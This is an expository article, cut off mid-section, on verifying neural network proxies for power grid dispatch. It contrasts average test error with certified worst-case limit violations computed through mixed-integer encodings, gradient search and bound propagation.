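# Average-case benchmarks and certified worst-case violation bounds for learned decision makers

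## Average error, worst observed error and certified bound

Engineers usually judge a neural network by its average performance on test examples not used in training. A network that sets the output of power stations may come within a fraction of a percent of the right answer on most test cases, yet assign a generator hundreds of megawatts (MW) more than it can produce on an untested case. Neural network verification is the field of computer science that covers untested cases, by treating the trained network as a mathematical function and proving statements about every input in a stated range. One such statement is that no combination of loads in the range pushes any generator more than 50 MW past its limit. The dispatch of power stations is a convenient first example because its limits are numbers and researchers have computed both the average and the worst violation for the same networks.

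### Optimal power flow and its fast imitators

A grid operator has to decide repeatedly how much power each generator should produce. The operator takes the loads, meaning the power that customers draw at each point of the grid, as given. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the generator outputs that meet those loads at the least cost without breaking a limit. Every generator has a minimum and a maximum output, every line has a rating above which it overheats, and the voltage at every bus (a node where lines, loads or generators connect) has to stay within a band.

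Real grids run on alternating current, whose equations are nonlinear. The voltage at bus i has a size Vᵢ and a phase angle θᵢ, and the active power that flows from the bus into the network is

Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines. A second equation of similar form governs reactive power, which delivers no net energy but supports the voltages. With these equations inside it the problem, AC-OPF for short, is nonconvex. The set of permitted operating points can even fall into separate pieces, as Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GridSFM*, point out.

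Engineers therefore often use a linear approximation called DC-OPF, although no direct current flows. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of learned methods for both versions, lists the approximation's assumptions: every voltage sits at its reference value (1.0 per unit), the angles at the two ends of a line differ only slightly, and the lines have negligible resistance compared with their reactance. The formula above then simplifies to Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ). If costs are also linear, DC-OPF is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. But DC-OPF leaves out voltage limits and reactive power, and a dispatch that meets every limit in the DC model can break limits on the real grid.

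Solving the AC version takes time, and the time is hard to predict. On a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid, Bhan and colleagues report 24 seconds at normal load and 83 seconds after a load increase of less than 10%. An operator can tolerate one such wait, but not the thousands needed to try out many combinations of demand, wind and sun. This has led to interest in proxies, neural networks that learn from solved examples to imitate the solver and replace its iterations with a single pass. Proxies can be up to 1,000 times faster, according to a 2022 article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine. In tests by Liu and colleagues on a 300-bus AC grid, a plain network and the power-flow calculation that completes its answer took about 18 milliseconds per case, while a method that used a conventional solver to repair the network's answer took about 1.6 seconds.

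A solver that converges returns a point within the limits, up to a small tolerance, but a proxy's calculations don't guarantee this. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own model, and where exact feasibility matters, they pass its output to a solver or move it to a nearby permitted point. Even balancing supply and demand requires an extra mechanism. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) let the neural network set every generator except one, the slack generator, which makes up the difference. Supply then always equals demand, but the slack generator has to absorb the errors in all the other settings, which can push it past its own limits.

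### Networks made of flat pieces

Most of the proofs concern networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each unit receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and the final output is again a weighted sum. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three ReLUs compute the larger of two numbers:

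max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The terms ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) reproduce x₂ whatever its sign, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) adds the difference if x₁ is larger.

For a fixed pattern of which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function. Different patterns give different linear functions, and these join continuously, so the network is piecewise linear and its graph consists of flat facets that meet at creases. The networks of Venzke and colleagues had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, which allows up to 2¹⁵⁰ patterns, about 10⁴⁵, though many of these may match no actual input. In the DC model, the flow on a line is a linear function of loads and generator outputs, so the amount by which the network's output violates a limit is also piecewise linear in the loads, and the worst case is the highest point on the graph of that function.

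### Four measures of violation

The violation v(x) is the amount by which the network's decision at input x exceeds a limit, or zero if the decision is within the limit. Where several limits of one kind apply, v(x) is the largest excess. The input domain D is the set of all inputs that a claim is meant to cover. Venzke and colleagues used every combination of loads in which each load is between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The last column of the table gives their results for generator limits on a standard 118-bus test grid, averaged over five trained networks.

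| Quantity | Definition | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation | Mean of v(x) over a test set | 8.21 MW |
| Worst observed violation | Largest v(x) that sampling or search has found | 149.4 MW |
| True worst case | Largest v(x) anywhere in D | 997.8 MW |
| Certified bound | A number U, with a proof that v(x) ≤ U everywhere in D | 997.8 MW |

No figure in the table can exceed the one below it, as long as the test inputs count among the observed ones. The average violation came from 20,000 test cases and is about 0.2% of the grid's maximum load of 4,242 MW. The worst observed violation came from all 100,000 cases the researchers generated for training and testing. The true worst case is nearly seven times the worst observed violation and almost a quarter of the maximum load. It equals the certified bound here because the researchers rewrote the network as a mixed-integer linear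 program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it completely. Stopping the solver early would still have given a valid upper bound, though possibly a higher one.

Testing approaches the true worst case from below, because every sample is a real input and a new one can raise the worst observed violation but never lower it. That figure can stay far too low even after a very large number of samples. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If a bad outcome requires only 20 of them to lie in one particular tenth of their ranges, independent uniform sampling finds such a combination on average once in 10²⁰ draws. The article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine makes the same point: past some number of samples, testing becomes impractical and still cannot rule out a worse prediction. A search that moves toward larger violations does better than blind sampling, but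 it can stop at a local maximum without revealing that a higher one exists.

A proof approaches the true maximum from above, as Bollig's three-ReLU network shows. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, so that the largest possible output is 1. The simplest proof bounds each term separately. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂) are each at most 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is always 0, so the output is at most 2. This bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and ReLU(x₂) reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1. Splitting the domain gives the exact maximum. Where x₁ ≥ x₂ the output is x₁, elsewhere it is x₂, and neither exceeds 1. Practical verifiers use both methods on a large scale. They pass bounds through the network layer by layer (bound propagation) and split into cases where the resulting bound is too loose.

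If sampling has found a violation of 149 MW and a proof gives a ceiling of 1,200 MW, the true worst case lies between them. A wide gap can result from a poor search or a loose proof, and the gap alone does not show which.

### What a verifier can settle

Verification software usually checks whether v(x) ≤ τ for every x in D, given a threshold τ. There are three possible results. "Proved" makes τ a certified bound. A counterexample, which is an input with a violation above τ, raises the worst observed violation, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. "Unknown" means that the software ran out of time or its method was too coarse. Repeating the check with other thresholds narrows the gap between the worst observed violation and the certified bound from both sides.

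A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it settles every claim given enough time. Term-by-term bounding of the three-ReLU network is sound but incomplete. It gives an upper bound of 2, so it returns "unknown" for the true claim that the output stays below 1.5. Adding case splitting makes it complete. A safety argument can rely on an incomplete verifier, which only leaves some true claims uncertified, but not on an unsound one, which may certify false claims.

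Complete verification is possible in principle because the number of on/off patterns is finite. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that fixing the state of every ReLU leaves only a linear program to solve. But there can be too many patterns to check one by one. Exact verification is NP-hard, so an algorithm that was fast on every network would also give fast algorithms for many famous problems for which none is known.

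Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, constructs a ReLU network whose maximum output is the solution value of MAX-CUT, an NP-hard problem. In MAX-CUT, the goal is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give every node i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. Give every edge two ReLUs, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and let the network output the sum over all edges. If the other inputs are fixed, the output is a convex function of any single input, so moving that input to the better of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. The maximum therefore occurs at a point where every input is 0 or 1. Such a point divides the nodes into two groups, and the output there is the number of edges between them. For a triangle the maximum is 2, because any division of three nodes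 into two groups leaves at least one pair together. For large graphs, a fast way to compute the network's exact worst case, which is its maximum output, would also solve MAX-CUT quickly.

Exact verification remains hard even for some very simple networks. Katz and colleagues had shown hardness for deep networks, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result to a single hidden layer with one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with many layers but only four ReLUs in each and a single input between 0 and 1. Deciding whether the output stays within a threshold is still coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for claims about all inputs. The paper also shows that the problem becomes easy with one ReLU per layer, but leaves the cases of two and three open for inputs anywhere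 between 0 and 1. Soltanalian's own theorem shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier is fast on every network, even after a little random noise is added to the weights. The hardness therefore does not depend on precisely matched weights.

These theorems all concern the hardest networks of a given kind. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that trained networks are typically hard, and Venzke and colleagues computed the exact worst-case violations of their networks in minutes on a laptop. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee that the same computation will finish for a larger network.

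### Claims about a range and claims about a point

Much of the verification literature proves local robustness, which is narrower than an upper bound over an operating range. A local robustness certificate guarantees that every input within a small distance of a given input receives the same label, such as every image close to a particular picture of a stop sign. The IEEE Power & Energy Magazine article describes an equivalent for neural networks that label a power grid's operating points secure or insecure. An optimiser starts from a point known to be secure and computes the nearest input at which the network's label changes. Every point closer than that is certified to receive the same label as the starting point.

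No practical number of local certificates adds up to a global one. If each of 100,000 samples on the 118-bus grid is certified within a box a tenth as wide as the domain in each of the 99 load directions, the boxes together cover at most one part in 10⁹⁴ of the domain. A global bound needs no such covering because its proof treats the whole domain at once, but it is harder to obtain because more ReLUs can be either on or off over a wider range.

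A global guarantee holds only within the input domain D. The guarantee of Venzke and colleagues assumes a fixed grid layout, the DC equations, and loads between 60% and 100%. Error can rise sharply outside such assumptions. Liu and colleagues took a plain network trained on ordinary conditions for the 118-bus DC grid and tested it, without retraining, on a heavily loaded version with different limits. Its prediction error rose from 0.711% to 78.020%. A certificate for the ordinary conditions would still have been valid, but it would not have applied to the heavily loaded version.

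### Costs that average out and limits that do not

The average is the right figure for cost, and a worst-case figure would mostly be a distraction. An operator who overpays slightly in one hour and not at all in the next cares about the total over the year. The mean over the test inputs estimates that total well, provided those inputs resemble the real ones.

Staying within a line's rating on a thousand afternoons does not make up for exceeding it by 500 MW on the next. A good average cost does not imply that the limits hold, either. On the 300-bus DC grid, Liu and colleagues found that simple linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost on average while violating network limits, because a wrong split of output between generators can leave the total cost almost unchanged and still shift the flows on the lines. Breaking a limit can even make a dispatch cheaper. The IEEE Power &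 Energy Magazine article raises a similar concern about accuracy, since a network may score 99% on a test set that leaves out the critical cases. A large observed violation is enough to reject a network, but when a limit must never be broken, accepting the network requires a certified upper bound on the violation over the whole input domain, even if the observed violations are small.

The certified bound does not show how often violations occur. The load pattern behind the 997.8 MW may occur every winter or never. Random samples can support claims about frequency, under assumptions about where the inputs come from, but this requires data on the loads, which cannot be obtained by analyzing the network's weights.

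## Exact worst-case violations for dispatch networks on grids of up to 300 buses

The certified 997.8 MW violation for the 118-bus grid comes from solving an optimisation problem for the loads that maximise the violation. Venzke and colleagues solved such problems for seven grids of 9 to 300 buses. A network with a single input is enough to show how the method works and why random tests can miss the violations it finds.

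### A three-ReLU network with a rare fault

Suppose a generator can produce at most 0.6 and the load x lies between 0 and 1, with other sources covering anything above 0.6. The right setting rises with the load up to 0.6 and then stays there. The following network gets this right for nearly every load:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.6) + 5 ReLU(x − 0.98).

The first two terms produce the right setting. The last term is a fault that adds unwanted output once the load passes 0.98. Above that point the violation is 5(x − 0.98), which reaches 0.1 at full load.

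If all loads are equally likely, the average violation is the area of a triangle with base 0.02 and height 0.1, which is 0.001. A random test lands in the faulty range with probability 0.02, so the probability that 20 independent tests find no violation is 0.98²⁰, or about two-thirds.

Checking each on/off pattern of the ReLUs gives the exact answer. The first ReLU is on for every positive load, so only the four combinations of the other two need checking.

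| ReLU(x − 0.6) | ReLU(x − 0.98) | Loads with this pattern | Output | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 0.6 | x | 0 |
| on | off | 0.6 to 0.98 | 0.6 | 0 |
| on | on | 0.98 to 1 | 0.6 + 5(x − 0.98) | 0.1 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The output is linear within each pattern, so its largest value there lies at an end of that pattern's range. The true worst case is therefore 0.1, at x = 1. No load produces the pattern in the bottom row, because x would have to be both below 0.6 and above 0.98.

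A network with 150 ReLUs has far too many patterns to list in such a table. Instead, we can describe them all together in a form that lets a solver rule out large groups of patterns without checking each one.

### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

Venzke and colleagues took their ReLU encoding from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), which used it to verify image classifiers. Let ẑ be the ReLU's input and z its output, and let l and u be bounds such that l ≤ ẑ ≤ u everywhere in the input domain. A binary variable b indicates whether the unit is on. Four linear constraints then reproduce z = max(ẑ, 0).

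| Constraint | If b = 1 (on) | If b = 0 (off) |
|---|---|---|
| z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − b) | z ≤ ẑ | z ≤ ẑ − l, which always holds |
| z ≥ ẑ | z ≥ ẑ | forces ẑ ≤ 0, because z is 0 |
| z ≤ u·b | z ≤ u, which always holds | z ≤ 0 |
| z ≥ 0 | forces ẑ ≥ 0, because z equals ẑ | z ≥ 0 |

The constraints force z = ẑ when b = 1 and z = 0 when b = 0. A positive input rules out b = 0, because z = 0 would violate z ≥ ẑ, and a negative input rules out b = 1, because z = ẑ would violate z ≥ 0. Engineers call this a big-M encoding, after the letter M that textbooks use for constants like l and u, which must be large enough that a constraint has no effect when it should not apply.

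For the faulty unit of the small network, ẑ = x − 0.98, so l = −0.98 and u = 0.02. The solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. This relaxation allows every output the real network can produce and more, so its maximum is never below the true one. It lets the faulty unit output up to 0.02x at load x, and the largest total output is 0.7, at x = 1. That is a violation of 0.1, so the relaxation is already exact. Bounding the three terms separately would have given a maximum output of 1 + 5 × 0.02 = 1.1 and a violation of 0.5.

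On larger networks, the relaxation usually gives a ceiling above the true worst-case violation. The solver then uses branch and bound. It sets one b to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, solves the relaxation for each, and drops any branch whose ceiling is no higher than a violation it has already found. It repeats this until the highest remaining ceiling equals the largest violation found, which means the MILP gap is zero and the answer is exact.

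The speed of this search depends heavily on l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the unit is provably on or off throughout the domain and needs no binary variable. When Tjeng and colleagues verified a classifier of handwritten digits, the solver averaged 0.08 seconds per image with l and u computed only for the permitted changes to that image, and 56.47 seconds with l and u computed for every possible image. They could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because most units do not switch within a small neighbourhood of an image. A bound over all loads between 60% and 100% does not have this advantage, so even 150 ReLUs can make the problem demanding.

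### The maximisation over loads

Let p̂ be the generator outputs that the network chooses for the loads d. The generator violation is the largest excess over any generator's maximum or shortfall below its minimum:

ν_gen = max(p̂ − p_max, p_min − p̂, 0).

The line violation requires the flows, which the DC equations give directly. The flow on a line is a weighted sum of the net power entering at each bus (generation minus load), with the slack bus left out. The weights are known as power transfer distribution factors. Each is the share of one extra megawatt, fed in at that bus and taken out at the slack bus, that travels over the line. With H for the matrix of these weights,

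ν_line = max(|H(generation − load)| − rating, 0).

The absolute value is there because power can overload a line in either direction.

To find the worst generator violation, the solver maximises ν_gen over all values of the loads, the unit inputs and outputs, and the binary variables, subject to these constraints:

- every load lies between 60% and 100% of its maximum;
- the input of each layer is the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant;
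- every ReLU satisfies the constraints in the table above;
- the slack generator supplies the total load minus the output of all other generators.

Further binary variables encode the "max" in the definition of the violation. The solution gives both the largest violation and a load pattern that causes it. For lines, ν_line replaces ν_gen.

Venzke and colleagues took three measures to keep the problem small, the first of which was to gradually set the smallest weights to zero during training until only 20% were left. Two of the four researchers, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), had already used the encoding in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* on networks that label operating points safe or unsafe. There, the same sparsity cut the average solving time on a 9-bus grid from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds, while test accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%.

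If a ReLU was on for every sample in the dataset, or off for every sample, they also fixed it in that state and removed its binary variable. This weakens the guarantee unless there is a separate proof that the ReLU cannot change state on other inputs.

Finally, they tightened l and u in stages. They started with rough values from interval arithmetic, which computes an upper bound on a weighted sum by multiplying positive weights by the previous layer's upper bounds and negative weights by its lower bounds. Next, they maximised and minimised each unit's output, first with the relaxation and then with the full mixed-integer problem.

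### Worst cases on seven grids

The seven test grids have between 3 and 199 loads. For each grid, the researchers drew 100,000 load patterns by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads each load's values evenly over its range, and solved the DC-OPF for every pattern. They trained on 80% of the results and tested on the rest. Training minimised the mean squared error of the predicted generator outputs, with no penalty for breaking a limit. For each grid, they trained five networks with the same 150-ReLU design and reported the averages.

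The networks performed well by the usual measure, with a mean error in generator output below 1% of the generators' operating range on every grid. The next table gives the average, worst observed and certified violations in megawatts, and the ratio of the certified violation to the worst observed violation.

| Buses | Loads | Generators: average | Observed | Certified | Ratio | Lines: average | Observed | Certified | Ratio |
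|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 | 1.02 | 37.2 | 120.0 | 3.2 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 | 32.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 | 2.07 | 180.0 | 974.1 | 5.4 |
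| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 | 5.0 |

On the 9-bus grid, sampling found a worst violation nearly as large as the proven maximum. That grid has only three loads, so 100,000 samples are about as many points as a regular lattice with 46 values for each load, and a lattice that fine would miss few large violations. The ratio for generators rises steadily with the size of the grid. The larger number of loads probably explains much of this rise, but the same 150 ReLUs also approximate the larger grids less accurately, which confounds the comparison.

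The ratio for lines does not follow that order. On the 118-bus grid, the largest line violation that the solver found was 510.8 MW. Over 100,000 cases in the data, the average was 1.35 MW and the maximum was 15.6 MW, so an engineer who looked only at the data might have covered the risk with a small safety margin.

The certificate for the 57-bus grid guarantees that no load pattern in the domain overloads any line. It does not show how much the networks contributed, since a grid with plenty of spare line capacity would also tolerate a fairly poor dispatch. The same networks could still push a generator 23.7 MW past its limit.

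Many of the worst violations involved the slack generator. If a network set each of the other 18 generators on the 118-bus grid 20 MW too low, the slack generator would have to produce 360 MW more than planned. The worst generator violation occurred at the slack generator in 18 of the 35 trained networks, and the worst line violation was on a line attached to the slack bus in 24. To lower the worst case, a designer could therefore start by spreading the imbalance over several generators.

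Tightening the bounds took 3.4 minutes on average, and solving the generator and line problems together took another 1.4 minutes. Later researchers accepted less exact bounds that were faster to compute, and handled grids of up to 2,869 buses.

### Distance from the best dispatch and extra cost

A dispatch can satisfy every limit and still be poor, so Venzke and colleagues also bounded how far the network's dispatch could be from the optimal one. For each generator, they divided the difference between the predicted and optimal output by the generator's operating range, then took the largest result over all generators. They also measured how much more the predicted dispatch cost than the optimal one, as a fraction of the cost of running the grid at full load.

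These bounds are harder to compute because the optimal dispatch changes with the loads, so the solver has to maximise the difference between the network's answer and the solution to a second optimisation problem. The researchers replaced this inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that exactly characterise the optimum of a linear program. They give each limit a multiplier μ ≥ 0, which is how much the cost falls when the limit is loosened by one unit. A dispatch is optimal if it meets all limits and some choice of multipliers balances the generators' costs, with μ equal to zero for every limit that the dispatch does not reach.

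If s is the room left under a limit, that last requirement is μ·s = 0. A product of two unknowns does not fit into a MILP, but another binary variable r and a large constant M can replace it:

s ≤ M·r and μ ≤ M·(1 − r).

When r = 0, the constraint has no slack, and when r = 1, the multiplier is zero. The researchers set M to 100,000 and confirmed after each run that it was not restricting the solution. This check is sensible, but a value of M that does not restrict the reported solution could in principle still exclude one with a larger violation.

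| Buses | Distance: observed | Certified | Extra cost: observed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 6.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 39 | 6.2% | 64.4% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 57 | 0.5% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 118 | 35.0% | 265.7% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

A distance of 265.7% means that one generator's setting is wrong by more than two and a half times its operating range, which is possible because these networks do not confine their outputs to the generators' ranges. Extra cost stays below 4% on all five grids, but this is only limited reassurance because a dispatch that breaks limits can be cheaper than any permitted one. On the 300-bus grid, the average extra cost over the test set was slightly negative. A bound on the cost after repairing the dispatch would be more useful, and later work computes one.

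The table stops at 118 buses because the solver did not reach a zero gap within three hours for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids. Solving both problems took 0.3 minutes on average for the four smallest grids and 25.6 minutes for the 118-bus grid. Every limit has a multiplier and so needs its own binary variable. The 118-bus grid has a lower and an upper limit for each of its 19 generators and 186 lines, which adds 410 binary variables to those of the dispatch network. The 300-bus grid adds 936. The violation bounds do not require comparison with an optimal dispatch, so they avoid these extra variables and remain practical on larger grids.

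### Training on a wider domain than the network serves

The load patterns behind the worst cases turned out to lie on the boundary of the input domain. Venzke and colleagues therefore kept the trained networks as they were and recomputed the bounds on smaller domains, cutting the same amount δ from both ends of every load's range:

(0.6 + δ) · maximum ≤ load ≤ (1.0 − δ) · maximum.

On the grids with 39, 57 and 118 buses, narrowing the range of each load to between 68% and 92% (δ = 0.08) cut all the bounds to less than 20% of their original values. For the 118-bus grid, the bound on generator violations fell from 997.8 MW to below 200 MW. The small network's worst violation also falls when the loads are restricted, and it is zero for loads up to 0.98.

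The researchers conclude that an operator who finds a bound too high can retrain the network on a wider domain than the one it will serve. This requires more training data but doesn't change the network's speed. Others have since tried this method on alternating-current grids.

With this remedy, the guarantee covers far fewer load patterns. Narrowing each of 99 ranges by 40% leaves about one part in 10²² of the original volume and excludes the hours when demand is highest everywhere. To include those hours, the operator would have to train on loads above 100%. But Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% because the DC-OPF often has no solution beyond it, which leaves the network without a correct answer to learn from.

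### ReLUs fixed from the data

The certificates' weak point is that the researchers removed the binary variables for ReLUs that never switched in the dataset. On average they fixed 17.1% of the units on and 39.4% off, or about 85 of the 150. In the encoding, setting b = 0 forces ẑ ≤ 0, so fixing a unit off removes from the search every load pattern that would turn it on. Fixing a unit on likewise removes every pattern that would turn it off.

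In the small network, if 20 random tests all fall below 0.98, the faulty ReLU is off in all of them. Fixing its b at 0 then limits the solver to loads up to 0.98, so it returns a worst case of exactly zero with a zero gap, although the true worst case is 0.1.

A fault of that width in a single load would show up in a dataset of 100,000 samples. But with 99 loads, high and low values largely cancel in the total. If all 99 loads had the same maximum, nearly every sample would have a total load between 75% and 85%, although the domain runs from 60% to 100%. Loads of unequal size widen that band somewhat. In such data, a unit that turns on only when total load exceeds 95% would appear to be always off. The worst cases also lie on the boundary of the domain, where samples are scarce.

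This restriction can only lower the reported maximum. Each violation the solver finds still comes from a real load pattern and the network's real response to it, so the networks do produce the violations in the tables. The main finding, that the data understate the worst case several times over, therefore stands, and the true ratios may be even larger. The restriction does cast doubt on the claim that nothing worse exists, most seriously for the 57-bus grid, where a single overload among the excluded patterns would make the certificate of zero line violations false.

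Venzke and colleagues cite *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) for the idea of fixing units. But that paper calls a ReLU stable only if it keeps its state for every permitted input, and it establishes this with proven values of l and u. Its appendix describes a separate shortcut, ReLU pruning, that does rely on training data. Pruning changes the network itself, replacing a unit that is always off on that data with zero and a unit that is always on with its own input. The verifier then analyses the same network that is used in practice, so the certificate remains sound.

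Venzke and colleagues may have altered their networks in the same way. In 2019, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had named "pruning ReLUs during training" as future work. If they did alter the networks, the certificates hold for the altered networks, and the averages do not change, because the fixed units behave identically on every sample. But the 2020 paper describes the units as fixed "in the MILP reformulation", which suggests that only the optimisation problem changed. The tightened bounds could also have supplied the missing proof, since a unit is always off if the upper bound on its ẑ is zero or less. The paper does not report how many of the fixed units had such a bound. If the researchers fixed the units before tightening, the tightened bounds would depend on the same restriction.

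Later papers from the same group do not settle the matter. In 2021, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis released *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* and *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. Both papers follow the 2020 method but give every ReLU a binary variable and do not describe fixing any of these variables from data. For ordinary networks with three layers of 20 ReLUs, the DC paper reports worst generator violations of 365, 572 and 1,725 MW on the grids with 39, 118 and 162 buses, compared with 270.6, 997.8 and 1,563.3 MW in 2020. The similar magnitudes are weak evidence against a gross underestimate in 2020, but the networks differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot confirm any single bound.

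*Supplementary Data and Code for "Learning Optimal Power Flow"* (2020), a 3.0 GB archive, makes it possible to check whether any of the units fixed on or off can change state. One way is to maximise the input of each unit fixed off, and minimise the input of each unit fixed on, over the full load domain with all other units free. This means solving about 85 additional problems per network, of the kind the researchers already solved to tighten their bounds. If no unit can change state, the published figures are exact. If some can, restoring their binary variables and solving again would give the true worst case, but the search would take longer.

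## Bounding dispatch networks for grids of up to 2,869 buses

On large grids, a general-purpose MILP solver is slow to close the gap between the largest violation it has found and its upper bound, because it is poor at finding load patterns that cause large violations and its upper bound starts far too high. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to search for such patterns and lowers the upper bound with α,β-CROWN, a program built mainly to verify image classifiers. The MILP encoding and the domain of 60% to 100% of each load come from Venzke and colleagues.

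The networks differ from the earlier ones in one respect. Two extra ReLUs per generator clip the raw output z to the generator's range:

p̂ = p_max − ReLU(p_max − (p_min + ReLU(z − p_min))).

The inner ReLU raises any value below the minimum to p_min, and the outer one lowers any value above the maximum to p_max, so no generator can break its limits. But no slack generator makes up the difference between supply and demand, so total generation can differ from total load. Nellikkath and colleagues therefore bounded this imbalance, as a percentage of the grid's maximum total load, and the worst line overload, as a percentage of the line's capacity.

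### Searching for bad loads with gradients

During training, a procedure called backpropagation computes how the error changes with each weight. With the weights held fixed, it can equally compute how a violation v changes with each load. Projected gradient ascent uses this to repeat two steps on a load pattern d:

- d ← d + λ∇v(d), which moves every load in the direction that increases the violation, with λ setting the size of the step;
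- d ← min(max(d, d_min), d_max), which returns any load that has left its permitted range to the nearest end of it.

Nellikkath and colleagues started from the fifty worst load patterns in a dataset of 10,000 and ran the searches in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

The result of a gradient search depends on where it starts. The faulty three-ReLU network's output should never exceed 0.6, but a fault adds 5(x − 0.98) once the load x passes 0.98. At x = 0.99 the violation has a slope of 5, so a search that starts there climbs to x = 1 and finds the true worst violation of 0.1. A search that starts at x = 0.5 never moves, because the violation and its slope are both zero there. Line overloads have the same flat regions, because every flow below the rating counts as zero overload. A gradient search that finds no overload is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

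A search for adversarial inputs doesn't have to prove anything about other inputs, so it can be applied to networks far too large for a MILP. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, tested a network with about 7.5 million parameters that predicts the voltages and reactive power resulting from given settings on a 14-bus alternating-current (AC) grid. An optimiser searched for settings where the prediction and the true AC solution disagreed. The mean squared error averaged 0.7 over the 87 inputs it found, compared with 0.0003 over the 48,600 training points.

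Most of those inputs came from a more targeted test. Starting from a training point, the optimiser searched for the smallest change that made the network predict an acceptable voltage (at least 0.94 per unit) at a bus where the real voltage was 0.90 or lower. It succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, and in one, changing a single voltage setting by 0.04 per unit was enough. Parker kept all loads fixed, so worse inputs probably exist, and the method does not bound how much worse they could be.

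### Interval bounds

The solver's ceiling depends on the bounds l and u on each ReLU's input. When a ReLU's input is 0, its true output is 0, but the relaxed version that the solver starts with allows any output up to −lu/(u − l). This limit is 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1, and 5 when l = −10 and u = 10. Loose bounds therefore allow outputs far above the true one, and the solver can rule these out only by branching.

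Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to get l and u. Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, write it in terms of the midpoint μ and half-width r of each input's range. A layer with weights W and constants b then has inputs to its ReLUs between

Wμ + b − |W|r and Wμ + b + |W|r.

Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives the ranges for the next layer. This takes little more computation than running the network. Tekeler and colleagues used the method on a grid of 8,316 buses with thousands of possible line outages, but they bounded the optimal value of the dispatch problem itself, without a trained network.

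The price is looseness. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the bound as potentially "quite weak for general networks", although they could train networks for which it was tight. It is weak because it treats quantities that depend on the same input as if they were independent. The faulty network is

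f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.6) + 5 ReLU(x − 0.98).

Interval arithmetic bounds the output's three terms separately, which gives the ceiling of 1.1 found earlier, although the true maximum is 0.7. The first term reaches 1 only at full load, where the second term subtracts 0.4.

### CROWN and the choice of slope

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, keeps track of this shared dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a unit is provably on or off, one line describes it exactly. For an unstable unit with input ẑ between l and u, two lines enclose the output:

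αẑ ≤ ReLU(ẑ) ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

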